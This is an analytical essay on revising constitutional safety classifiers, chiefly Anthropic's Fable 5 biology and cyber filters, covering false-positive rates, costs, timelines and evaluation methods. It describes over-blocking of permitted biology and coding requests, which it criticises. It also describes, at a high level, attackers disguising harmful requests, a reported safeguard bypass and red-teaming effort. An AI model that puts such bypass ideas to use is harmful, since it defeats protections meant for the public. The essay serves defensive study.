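Anthropic says its classifier became better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which is the safer kind of change. The rewritten rules and new training data make this claim believable, but outsiders can't confirm it because the diagram has no scale and the company published no measurements with it.

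The margin also offers some protection against deception. Anthropic points out that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. On the diagram, they try to move a red or orange request to the left until it passes for a green one. With a wide margin, they have to disguise the request more heavily and may lose the detail they need. A narrower margin therefore weakens this protection, even if the classifier judges honest requests perfectly.

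The picture puts all requests on a single line, which real requests don't fit. Raising a threshold moves the boundary for all of biology, but new rules can move it a long way for lab results and leave it where it was for virology. Anthropic's list of newly allowed topics suggests that the company used the rewrite to make this kind of selective change.

### What fell by 85%

In Anthropic's own testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks, the requests that the filter sends to the weaker model, by about 85% across its products. This figure includes both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it is not a false-positive rate, which is the share of permitted requests that the filter blocks.

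The difference matters, as an invented test shows. Suppose the launch filter blocks 1,000 biology requests, of which 900 are benign and 100 are ones that Anthropic still wants to block. The new filter blocks 150, a fall of 85%. There is more than one way to arrive at that number:

| | Benign requests blocked | Requests rightly blocked | Total blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
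| New filter, if it misses nothing | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| New filter, if it misses 40 of the 100 | 90 | 60 | 150 |

The last row would be a serious security failure, yet it shows the same drop in fallbacks. Calculating a false-positive rate also requires the number of benign requests that the filter let through, which the table doesn't include. The new filter in the middle row would have a false-positive rate of 5% if people had asked 1,000 benign questions in total, and under 2% if they had asked 3,000.

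Anthropic says it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. If that is close to literally true and the mix of questions stayed the same, an 85% fall in blocked queries means the new filter still sends roughly 15% of biology requests to the weaker model. These would include both the professional research that Anthropic means to block and any requests still blocked by mistake.

In September, Anthropic reported in *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version of the model, that the safeguards fire 85% less often for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. This claim is narrower than the August one, which covered all biology fallbacks. If only the elementary and medical blocks fell by 85% and the rest stayed, the total must have fallen by less. Both claims can be accurate only if nearly all of the original fallbacks were elementary or medical, or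 if the new filter also blocks less of everything else. The first possibility is quite plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, though the September wording may just be a loose restatement of the August figure. The August version is safer to cite.

Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that the new classifier misses, or reports how well it held up when people tried to get past it. The September announcement describes stress-testing of the cybersecurity safeguards by two outside organisations commissioned for the work, but no equivalent testing for biology. Anthropic may have run such tests and kept the results private for good reason, since a detailed report of weaknesses would help attackers, as would the constitution itself. The public evidence for this revision therefore shows that many more questions get through, but not how much protection, if any, Anthropic gave up.

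### Why the effect would differ between products

The update changed only the biology classifier, so the 85% applies only to fallbacks caused by biology. It did not reduce fallbacks for other reasons, such as cybersecurity. How much difference users noticed therefore depended on what they used the model for.

Suppose biology causes 60 of every 100 fallbacks on a chat service and 10 of every 100 on a programming tool. If biology fallbacks fall by 85% on both and all others stay the same, the total drops by 51% on the chat service and 8.5% on the programming tool.

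Those shares are invented, but the real ones probably differ in the same direction. People ask a chatbot about their symptoms and their homework. Programmers are much more likely to set off the cybersecurity classifier, and Anthropic warns users on its help page to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks.

A programmer could therefore have read about an 85% improvement and noticed hardly any change. Anyone planning a revision can avoid promising customers too much by first finding out which classifier causes the blocks on each product.

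### What stayed blocked, and the biologists' complaint

After the update, Fable 5 still sent dual-use biology queries to Opus 5. Anthropic's examples are virology, toxicology and molecular design, and the help page also lists drug design. According to that page, this happens to "a large fraction" of such queries, so evidently not all of them are rerouted. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research and drug development.

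Mistakes on simple questions didn't disappear either. On the day of the announcement, Constantin (2026) quoted an observer's joke in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain how babies are made. Constantin also mentioned users whose sessions had stopped mid-task during the weeks of adjustment. Anthropic concedes that some false positives are inevitable within the safety margin.

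A wrong block can also affect later answers. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with the Opus model after a fallback until the user switches back, and the original message may then set off the filter again. The checks cover everything the model reads, including web search results, files and Claude's memory of the user, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

The blogger Cremieux, in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, had raised a similar worry about the launch filter, suggesting that merely having a history of interest in biology could count against a user. He also objected that the safeguards blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. His larger concern was that Anthropic, by advertising how dangerous its models were, was inviting harsh regulation of biotechnology and might halt work on AI for the laboratory sciences, which he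 thought could speed up the discovery of new therapies for decades.

Anthropic replies that dangerous and beneficial biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from work isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that allowed all such requests from researchers would also allow them from anyone who could imitate a researcher. The company also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which reports that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

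The update largely resolves the complaint about health questions and coursework, and Anthropic changed course so soon that it seems to have agreed with the critics about those. It helps working scientists much less. Unutmaz's question about cancer research might now pass as educational, but a follow-up about designing a molecule to test one of the answers probably wouldn't.

Scientists are missing considerable help with molecular design. For the September announcement, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the designs worked, where 10–15% is typical. Ordinary users of Fable 5.1 can't get that help because molecular design goes to Opus. The result also supports Anthropic's caution, since skill at designing proteins can be applied to more than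 medicines. The argument about professional research is about who should have access, and no wording of the rules can settle that as long as the filter's only input is text.

Anthropic has therefore handled professionals' access separately, through its Life Sciences Verification Program. As of September, it had enrolled the first participants, and only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 for the time being.

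The biology rules for everyone else haven't changed since August. Fable 5.1 launched in September with the same biology safeguards, and the help page for both versions still lists 6 August as the biology classifier's last update. The page's one hint about the classifier's accuracy is in its explanation of billing. Anthropic charges for requests that the biology classifier blocks before any answer appears, but not for such blocks in cybersecurity. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks, and that it applies to biology because biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic evidently measures those rates but has published only the ranking.

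## How long does a revision take, and what does it cost?

Anthropic spent several weeks revising Fable 5's biology rules, but the computing probably took only a few days. A developer can generate data and train a classifier quickly and, by the standards of an AI company, cheaply. People need much longer to settle the rules, study the new classifier's mistakes and try to bypass it.

### What the 2025 claim of speed rests on

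Sharma and colleagues say they adapted their classifiers "quickly" when they noticed vulnerabilities, but they don't say whether that took hours or weeks. Because a vulnerability is a failure to enforce the existing rules, their remark is mainly about repairs and only indirectly about changing the rules.

Their statement that they collected no data by hand is more informative. A developer who relies on human labellers has to find real examples of what a new rule covers, which may be rare or dangerous to collect, and pay people to judge them. A language model can write examples as soon as the rule exists, which removes one slow step, but how long the other steps take is still unknown.

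The team also trained classifiers on two different constitutions, but it did not run a test in which it edited a rule in an existing constitution, timed the work, and compared the classifier before and after.

The team came closer to such a comparison when it applied its improved methods to the broader weapons rules that the prototype had enforced. Refusals of Claude.ai traffic fell from about 44% to 1.74%. One of the improvements was a much longer harmless list, which is the kind of edit a revision involves. But the team had also reset the thresholds and made other changes to the classifier, so it is unknown how much of the drop came from the longer list.

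### The published durations

Anthropic's published timings measure quite different things, and none of them isolates a single edit.

| Work | Time | What the time includes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 biology classifier | 58 days from launch to replacement | rewriting, expert feedback, new data, retraining, checks, and 19 days with the model offline |
| Fable 5 cyber classifier | 19 days from suspension to return | building the classifier and talks with the US government |
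| Shadow deployment of the January 2026 system | 1 month | recording decisions on live traffic |
| Red teaming of the January 2026 system | about 1,736 hours of work | attempts by many testers |

The new biology classifier went live on 6 August, 58 days after the launch, and Anthropic announced it the next day. The company says it rewrote the constitution "over the past several weeks", but it is unclear whether that period includes the later steps it describes. Because the model was suspended for part of the time, users could run into the old filter on only about 39 of the 58 days. Anthropic could keep working on the biology rules while the model was offline, but it also had an urgent cybersecurity problem to deal with.

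A rough calculation suggests that little of this was machine time. Suppose the developer needs 200,000 dialogues of 1,500 tokens each, plus ten augmented versions of every dialogue, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens. If 1,000 copies of a model each write 50 tokens a second, they would finish in about 18 hours. Training an 8-billion-parameter classifier on this data takes roughly 100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor), or about 12 hours on eight GPUs. Going from edited rules to a trained classifier would take a little over a day.

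Few developers will get what they want from the first run. After each run, somebody has to decide whether the mistakes come from the rule, the examples or the threshold. *HaloGuard 1.0*, which describes an open classifier built from a written constitution, reports a mistake that came from the examples. In an early design, the developers translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers had to rebalance the data so that every language had both harmful and harmless examples.

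Automated checks also need supervision. HaloGuard's developers used a model to check whether translations of harmful requests had kept their meaning. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, found to be accurate. The developers switched the check off for Amharic and some other languages. If they had relied on it, the classifier's training data would have included hardly any harmful requests in Amharic.

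If each round takes a day and a half of computing and three or four days of reading and correcting, five rounds take about five working weeks. That would fit "several weeks", although Anthropic has not said how many rounds it needed.

### How far testing can be shortened

Red-teaming can be finished in fewer days if more testers work at the same time. Twenty-five people working full-time could put in 1,736 hours in two weeks. But a hundred people working for an afternoon each would be a poor substitute, since serious weaknesses take one person a long time to find. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only high-risk vulnerability in their final system took 30 hours to discover. The one attack that got answers to every test question despite their earlier exchange classifier took 100 hours. If those times are typical, at least some testers need a week or more with the new classifier.

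The month of shadow deployment, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, is harder to use as a guide because Cunningham and colleagues were testing a new design and don't explain why they chose a month. A busy service can measure its overall refusal rate in much less time. At a rate of 0.05%, a million exchanges contain about 500 refusals, which is enough to measure the rate and more than most teams would want to read.

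The shadow deployment should last longer when people rarely ask about the changed topic. If one exchange in 100,000 is about a toxicology result, a million exchanges will contain only about ten, and the developer may have to wait for more or write test questions instead.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention a shadow deployment for the biology classifier. Fable 5 had been back for only 36 days when the replacement went live, too short a time for several weeks of rewriting followed by a full month on live traffic. Anthropic must have overlapped the steps, used a shorter trial or relied on offline tests.

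### The cyber classifier: a faster case

Anthropic built another classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, under much more pressure. Amazon researchers had reported a way around one of the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and US export controls followed, according to Lacsina's *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone on 12 June.

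The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the model returned the next day with a new cyber classifier. So Anthropic had the classifier ready within 19 days of the suspension and 22 days of Fable 5's launch. The technical work may have taken much less time, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government then.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The figure covers only that technique. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* adds that Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin, warned that the classifier might flag legitimate coding and debugging more often, and expected to refine it over the following weeks.

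Anthropic could work so fast partly because it was tightening the filter. A developer in a hurry can block too much, send the affected users to an older model and fix the overblocking later, as Anthropic also did with biology at launch. Loosening a filter quickly is riskier because mistakes let dangerous requests through, possibly without anyone noticing.

None of these accounts describes a change to a constitution. Anthropic aimed the classifier at the specific behaviour in Amazon's report, so the 19 days probably show how fast the company can repair a weakness. Rewriting the cybersecurity rules may well take longer.

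### Repairs and changes of rule

A developer can repair a weakness without changing the constitution. If a forbidden request gets past the filter in some disguise, the developer adds disguised examples, labelled according to the existing rules. The old labels remain correct, experts don't have to debate what the filter should allow, and the first test is whether the disguise still works. Changing a rule can make old labels wrong, and somebody has to decide what the new ones should be.

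Research on fast repairs is slightly older than constitutional classifiers. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how well a defence could learn to stop a whole family of attacks after seeing only a few of them. They had a language model write many variations on each observed attack and compared five ways of using these variations. Fine-tuning an input classifier on them worked best.

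After the researchers observed one example of each attack strategy, this method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of related attacks outside that set by a factor of more than 15. At those factors, an attack that had worked 48% of the time would work 0.2% of the time if it was of the same kind, and 3.2% if it was a related one. One example is enough to begin with, but the classifier still trains on many variations written by the model, and the results also depended on how many there were and how good they were.

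The experiment measured speed by the number of examples, but a developer needs to know how many days a revision takes, including the time to discover the attack and to test and release the repaired classifier. The attacks and filters also date from 2024, so the factors are better as evidence that the method can work than as a forecast for current systems.

Three of the five researchers, Peng among them, also worked on both constitutional-classifier papers, and the 2025 paper recommends rapid response as an additional defence. *AdaptiveGuard* later tested a series of ten such repairs to one filter. HaloGuard's developers describe a continuous version, in which red teaming keeps supplying new attacks. In the case of the Fable 5 cyber classifier, a company made this sort of repair on a live product while a government waited for the result.

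Since then, more of the effort has gone into learning about attacks early. Lacsina reports that Anthropic announced a bug bounty for jailbreaks. According to Financial Express, Anthropic also wants to work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is and how urgently developers should respond. Such a scale could prevent some hasty repairs. Anthropic said that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found with the Amazon technique, which suggests the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere.

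### What a revision might cost

Anthropic has not published the size of its training sets or the cost of a revision. The estimate below uses invented figures for the dialogues from the timing example and assumes that the developer regenerates everything and pays ordinary prices.

| Step | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the dialogues | 200,000 dialogues of 1,500 tokens, at $20 per million tokens written | $6,000 |
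| Augmentation | ten copies of each dialogue, written by the same model | $60,000 |
| Training | 100 GPU-hours at $3 an hour | $300 |
| Staff | three people for five weeks, at $5,000 a week each | $75,000 |

The training figure comes from a common rule of thumb. For each token, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter, two to compute the model's output and four to work out how to adjust the weights. For 8 billion parameters and about 3 billion tokens, that gives

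6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second needs about 100 hours (360,000 seconds) for this. Ten attempts would cost only $3,000. The table leaves out the cost of the writing model's input and of the model that checks the examples, but input usually costs less per token than output.

Augmentation is by far the most expensive automated step, but also the easiest to make cheaper. A small program can change an example's format or capitalisation for almost nothing, and a cheaper model may be good enough for paraphrases. HaloGuard's developers used such programs to vary their translated examples at no extra generation cost. A company that runs its own models would also pay less than the list price.

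Testing can cost more than all the computing. In the bug bounty for their first prototype, Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000, with up to $15,000 for a single report. They estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which works out to about $20 an hour.

The $95,000 works out to about $20 an hour for 4,720 hours of testing. That is very little for skilled work, and it was possible because most of the money depended on results. If a developer hired testers at $100 an hour, the same hours would cost $472,000. The $95,000 also leaves out the cost of the employees who ran the programme and read the reports. A small revision wouldn't need testing on this scale, but if the budget did include it, saving a few thousand dollars on data would make little difference.

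Shadow deployment also costs money to run, because the new classifier has to read real conversations. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic for the 2025 paper, an average exchange had about 19,900 tokens, nearly all of them input. If a small classifier costs $1 per million tokens read, screening a million exchanges costs about $20,000. In the newer cascade, where the probe sends only 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, screening the same million would cost about $1,100.

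### Real figures from an open classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0*, which Astroware AI and an Indian university published in July 2026, gives the details that Anthropic keeps private. Its constitution has 46 policies, divided into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. The developers used these to build 1,259,451 examples. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a forbidden topic, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests.

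Training on two H100 GPUs took 8 hours for the smaller version, which has 0.8 billion parameters, and 31 hours for the larger, which has 4 billion. That is 16 and 62 GPU-hours, or about $48 and $186 at the price assumed above.

These runs also test the rule of thumb. HaloGuard's developers trained on the data three times, in sequences of up to 1,200 tokens. They give two conflicting counts of the sequences, 452,180 and 703,815, so the total was at most 1.6 or 2.5 billion tokens, depending on which count is right. The rule predicts 27 to 42 GPU-hours for the larger model, but the real run took 62. The 100 hours in the estimate above may therefore be too low by about a factor of two, but training would still cost under $1,000.

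In its developers' own tests, the smaller version of HaloGuard averaged 90.9 on seven public benchmarks and the larger about 92, against 87 for the best competing open filter. The score, called F1, runs up to 100 and combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that were actually harmful. So a few hundred dollars' worth of training can produce a respectable filter. HaloGuard has an easier task than Anthropic's classifiers, though, because it reads only the request, not the answer. A good benchmark score also doesn't mean that it would withstand weeks of attacks by paid experts.

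### What fine subcategories save

HaloGuard's constitution would make a partial regeneration particularly cheap, because each subcategory has only about 430 examples on average. If an edit affected ten subcategories, the developer would replace about 4,300 examples, a third of one percent of the set. If each example were a 1,500-token dialogue, as in the estimate above, that would cost about $130, compared with $38,000 for regenerating everything. HaloGuard's real examples are much shorter, so both costs would be lower.

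Finding the affected examples would also be easy, because each one is labelled with its policy, category and subcategory, and paired examples are linked to each other. In the invented poisons filter, by contrast, the old category was so broad that a model had to read everything in it. HaloGuard's harmful subcategories also name the innocent topics that the classifier is most likely to confuse with them. The arson entry lists fire investigation and the teaching of fire science, so a developer who changed the arson rule would know to check those topics.

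Most of the replaced examples would probably be translations, since only 37% of the training data is originally English. The developers allow each subcategory at most eight examples in each non-English language, but there are 46 such languages. The translations are short, with a median of 51 tokens, so replacing them costs little. Checking them is harder, as the Amharic trial showed.

The saving depends on how well the edit fits the constitution's subcategories. Each harmful subcategory has a harmless counterpart that approaches the same topic from one of nine legitimate angles, such as history, law or journalism. A stricter rule on historical questions could affect hundreds of subcategories across every harmful policy. Somebody also has to write and maintain all those entries. Even after a very small edit, the developer would still train on the whole set, for the full 8 or 31 hours, and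 test the result. HaloGuard's developers describe regenerating thin parts of the data, but they don't report how long a rule change took.

### Why a cheap revision may be weaker

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on smaller and larger parts of their training set and compared them at the same false-positive limits. The classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. In an experiment that used a quarter of the training data, adding more kinds of augmentation also generally helped.

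The researchers also compared classifiers of five sizes, and robustness rose with each increase in size. At equal robustness, the larger ones generally raised fewer false alarms on difficult chemistry questions. The researchers give the amounts of data only relative to one another, so an outsider can't work out how much protection another $10,000 of data would buy.

A developer who halves the data to meet a deadline may get a classifier that follows the new rule in ordinary use but is easier to defeat with an attack. Ordinary users would have no reason to notice the weakness. If the developer changes the rules and shrinks the training set in the same revision, they will also have trouble telling which change made the classifier less robust.

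Partial regeneration avoids this problem for the set as a whole, because most of the old data remains, but the new examples can still have too little variety. Suppose the old examples of a forbidden topic came in thirty languages and many styles, and the developer covers a newly forbidden topic with a few hundred plain English questions. The classifier would block plain English questions on the new topic, but attackers could get around the new rule much more easily than the old ones. The new examples need about as much variety as the old ones, so cutting augmentation is a bad way to save money.

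Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse, and they recommend checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer from an unprotected model. Cunningham and colleagues found that training the probe on more than about a quarter of their exchanges did not improve it, so a developer can cut the cost of retraining the probe by using less data.

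## Does the retrained classifier follow the new rules?

A developer can complete every step of a revision and still get a classifier that doesn't follow the new rule. The classifier is trained on examples that another model generated from the constitution, not on the constitution itself. Even a clear edit can therefore have an uncertain effect on cases the examples leave out.

### How meaning gets lost

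The rule itself may be too loosely worded. The rule in the poisons filter didn't specify whether to allow a question that both a toxicologist and a poisoner might ask, so that choice was left to the model that writes the examples. Similarly, the chemical-weapons constitution of 2025 allows "very basic or vague" information about chemical weapons but doesn't define how basic the information has to be. Sharma and colleagues report that their automated grading of red-teaming results sometimes failed to make much the same distinction, between general knowledge and specific, usable instructions. Models that write or label training examples probably make similar mistakes.

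Even when the rule is clear, a language model tends to write typical examples. Suppose it writes 1,000 permitted questions, of which 970 name a substance and a reading and ask what the result means, and 30 are hard cases that a toxicologist would have to think about. A classifier could get 97% of them right by learning that a number followed by a unit means a medical question. A high score on more questions from the same model would then be poor evidence that the classifier had learned the rule.

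Wrong labels tend to collect in the hard cases, where a spot check easily misses them. If 5% of the examples are close to the boundary and 15% of those have the wrong label, more than 99% of the whole set is still labelled correctly. A reviewer who reads 200 random examples will find one or two errors and may well conclude that the labels are fine. A better sample comes from the hard cases, such as examples on which several labelling models disagree.

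The synthetic requests may also differ from what people send. A model asked for a question about a lead test result will probably write a sentence or two, while a real user may paste in a whole lab report and ask about it halfway through a long conversation. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) measured one effect of such a mismatch. They built a small model for routine office decisions, such as which department should handle a letter from a court, and adjusted its confidence on synthetic data. On a public set of short requests, the adjustment made its probabilities worse, raising the error measure from 0.123 to 0.232. A safety filter could similarly end up with a threshold that suits synthetic questions but not real ones. Sharma and colleagues avoided some of this problem by setting their thresholds on real conversations.

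### One set of rules, two very different filters

Sharma and colleagues' prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, while its successor enforced the same broad weapons rules and refused about 1.74%. A higher threshold alone can't explain the drop, because it would also have let more attacks through. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme, 0.5% of attacks succeeded against the prototype's two classifiers, and the newer classifiers did at least as well. The comparison somewhat favours the newer classifiers, because the testers had aimed their prompts at the prototype.

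The cause of the drop is unclear because the team changed several other things at once, including the length of the harmless list. But the harmful half of the constitution probably stayed the same, so a description of forbidden content determines only part of a filter's behaviour.

Technical choices affect a classifier's performance even when the rules stay the same. Sharma and colleagues compared two designs. In one, the model completes a sentence saying whether the dialogue was harmful. In the other, an added layer produces a score. The first worked better for both the input and output classifiers, especially the input classifier, possibly because the model also receives a prompt that describes its task. The team still used the added layer for the output classifier because it made checking an answer token by token simpler. The starting model also affected performance, as described earlier.

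To find out what an edit did, a developer should therefore train two classifiers by the same method, one on the old constitution and one on the new. Comparing the new classifier with the one already in use would mix the effect of the edit with the effects of everything else that has changed since that one was trained. The extra training run takes few resources, although generating fresh data for the old rules too would take more.

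### What the harmless list contributes

Sharma and colleagues measured the harmless list's gain of over 40% in robustness by retraining the classifiers without the list's synthetic examples while keeping the fixed pool of ordinary benign text. The paper doesn't make clear whether the figure means percentage points or a relative increase. Either way, the benign pool didn't replace the list, probably because ordinary requests rarely come close to weapons chemistry.

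Removing any one of the list's three groups also hurt the classifiers, and no single group mattered most to both. A developer who wants to shorten the list will therefore have trouble finding entries that are safe to cut.

However, removing a group also shrinks the training set, and the same paper shows that classifiers trained on less data catch fewer attacks. The researchers don't mention replacing the removed examples, so some of the loss may come from having less data rather than from the missing categories. An edit that moves a few entries from one list to the other might do less damage than these experiments suggest.

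Adding more harmless examples doesn't always stop a classifier from blocking harmless prompts. The team had a model generate attacks and at first trained on every attack that appeared to succeed. The resulting classifiers blocked too many harmless prompts. Many of those attacks had produced answers that didn't address the original question, so the team added a check that the answer contained enough of what a helpful-only model would have said.

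The remaining attacks and the benign questions that balanced them usually made up less than 2% of the training examples. This material improved the prototype, but the team left it out of the chemical-weapons version because the benign examples were too close to the harmful categories and made the data noisy.

Some of the noise may come from benign conversations with several turns. A conversation could begin with a question about what sarin is, move on to details that the rules forbid, and still keep its benign label.

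### Harder chemistry, more mistakes

The false-positive rate of the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers depended heavily on the type of material. The table shows how much of each type they blocked. The figures in the first and third rows exclude what the guarded model refused on its own.

| Material | Blocked by the classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations on any subject | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU | 1.5% |
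| 1,000 real conversations about chemistry | 3.4% |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA | 26% |

A model picked the real chemistry conversations out of WildChat by topic, so a few may have contained requests that the rules forbid. The true rate of mistakes could therefore be slightly below 3.4%. The guarded model refused 3.6% of the conversations on its own, so the classifiers nearly doubled the refusals.

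The constitution doesn't forbid the questions in either MMLU or GPQA, but the classifiers blocked GPQA's graduate-level questions about seventeen times as often as MMLU's. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier doesn't understand difficult chemistry well enough. Larger classifiers had lower error rates, which supports this explanation, but the researchers compared sizes at only 20% robustness, so the benefit of a larger classifier might be different for a filter strict enough to use.

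The harmless list may also contribute to the problem, because its chemistry entries cover everyday products, industry and high-school laboratories but not university-level synthesis. A model that writes examples from these entries is unlikely to produce anything like a GPQA question. The two explanations call for different fixes. A developer can add an entry to the list in an afternoon, but fixing a lack of understanding requires a bigger classifier, which costs more to run.

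The poisons filter's rule permitting test results might work well for common blood tests but fail for a specialist's question about an unusual metabolite. A clearer rule wouldn't help if the classifier can't tell how the metabolite relates to poisoning.

### Turning wrong blocks into new rules

Developers can also use a classifier's mistakes to improve the constitution, as Sharma and colleagues did when they added wrongly blocked categories to the harmless list and retrained. They expect a more detailed list to improve the classifiers further, but call these experiments preliminary, give no figures and don't say how many rounds they ran.

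In the poisons filter, the first round might show that the classifier still blocks questions about carbon monoxide alarms. The developer adds "household gas alarms" to the harmless list and retrains. The next version allows those questions but blocks questions about snakebites, so the developer adds those to the list too. Anthropic's rewrite for Fable 5 was similar but larger, mainly adding detailed exemptions after users complained about blocked questions.

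This loop can only loosen the filter, because it starts from blocked requests. If the classifier lets a forbidden question through, it doesn't appear among the blocks, so nobody adds anything to the harmful list. To tighten the filter, the developer needs another way to find mistakes, such as red teaming. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution regularly to address weaknesses found in testing, which would cover both kinds of error.

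The new entries also have to be narrow. Adding "exam questions in chemistry" would probably bring down the 26% on GPQA, but attackers can also phrase requests as exam questions. If the developer takes the blocked examples from the same conversations used to set the thresholds, the next measured false-positive rate will be too low. It is safer to reserve some conversations only for measurement.

### Filters that read the rules themselves

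Some newer filters receive their rules along with every request, so no part of a changed rule can be lost in turning it into training data. Yet many of these filters don't follow a changed rule reliably.

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) gave filters a list of rules, along with conversations that broke at least one. They then deleted only the broken rules, so the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned step by step first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned to apply custom rules, changed its verdict correctly in only 36%.

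The 64% may overstate how well Qwen3-4B without reasoning follows the shortened list. It caught violations poorly even with the full list, and a filter that tends to answer "safe" passes this test easily. The other two results are easier to compare, because Qwen3-4B with reasoning and DynaGuard had nearly the same F1 score with the full list, 55 and 57. After the deletion, DynaGuard kept blocking far more often than Qwen3-4B with reasoning did.

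Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about rules. They may be right, but they compared models of different sizes rather than one model before and after fine-tuning. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison that suggests otherwise. When researchers swapped the descriptions attached to "yes" and "no", a general-purpose decision model changed about half its answers, while fine-tuned ones changed at most 6.5%.

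Li and colleagues also reordered the rules without changing them, which shouldn't affect accuracy. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while that of GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised filter, rose from 60.7% to 67.1%. Constitutional classifiers can't make this mistake because they don't receive the list of rules. But a classifier retrained after the developer deletes a harmful category could keep blocking content in that category if the remaining categories teach it that the whole topic is dangerous.

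*PolicyShiftGuard* also uses a stricter test that pairs one image with two rules and counts the pair as correct only if both decisions are right. The table compares this pair score with F1, and both have a maximum of 100.

| Filter | F1 | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
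| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

The first row shows how misleading F1 can be. On a test where half the cases break the rules, a filter that blocks everything has an F1 of about 67 but gets no pair right. GuardReasoner-VL-3B was close to that, with an accuracy of 52%, when random guessing would get about 50%.

The results also offer some support for retraining. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right 86% of the time on the kinds of rules it had trained on, but only 70% of the time on new kinds. People did about equally well on both, so the new rules weren't harder to understand. The filter evidently applied a rule better after training on examples of it, even though it was given the text of every rule.

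The form of the training mattered too. PolicyShiftGuard's developers added a penalty that compares the two sides of each pair:

penalty = max(0, m − (score when forbidden − score when allowed))

Here m is the gap the developers want between the two scores. If m is 2 and the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the gap is 1 and the penalty is 1. Once the gap reaches 2, the penalty is zero. With this penalty, the larger model's F1 rose from 72.9 to 76.9. When the developers trained the model further on boundary examples without the penalty, its F1 fell to 59.2.

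Adding borderline examples can make a filter worse if training treats each one separately. A developer could apply the same penalty to a forbidden question and a closely matched permitted one when training a constitutional classifier, but would first have to check that the result for images carries over to text.

### Checking that an edit took effect

The best test of an edit is a set of paired questions that differ only in the detail that decides the label. Suppose the developer of the poisons filter writes 200 such pairs, each with one permitted question and one forbidden one. The old classifier blocks every question, so it labels 50% of the questions correctly but never gets both questions in a pair right. The new classifier allows 180 of the permitted questions and blocks 150 of the forbidden ones.

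The retrained classifier is now right on 82.5% of the questions, but it gets both questions right in at most 150 pairs, and possibly in only 130. The separate error counts also show that the bigger problem is the 50 forbidden questions it lets through. A total such as the 85% fall in Fable 5's biology fallbacks doesn't separate the two kinds of error. Even if the classifier had blocked all 200 forbidden questions, its true miss rate could be as high as 1.5%, so a dangerous topic needs a larger test.

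The developer also needs pairs for rules that did not change, to catch negative flips, cases that the old classifier judged correctly and the new one gets wrong. A classifier with a good average score can still do badly in a particular category. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a test based on the official safety policies of online platforms, reports that filters' F1 scores typically had a standard deviation of more than 10% across categories.

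Experts should label the test questions using the written rule, without seeing the intended answers or each other's labels. If two toxicologists disagree about a question, the rule is probably unclear, and fixing the wording takes less work before anyone generates training data from it.

Some rules can also be applied by a program. For *PolicyShiftGuard*, three models recorded simple facts about each image, such as whether it shows a weapon, and a program then applied the rules to those facts. All three models agreed on 97.5% of about 476,000 facts. When a rule changes, the developers only need to run the program again. The poisons developer could record whether a question mentions a test result and whether it asks how to avoid detection, but this approach won't work for a criterion like "very basic".

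A classifier can also pass a test by using superficial cues. If nearly all the permitted questions begin with "My doctor" and none of the forbidden ones do, the classifier may have learned only that phrase. Antunes and colleagues look for such shortcuts by training a simple classifier on surface features like length and particular phrases. If it predicts the real labels better than shuffled ones, which it can match only by chance, the data contains a shortcut and they rewrite the material. They also plant shortcuts to check that this method can find them.

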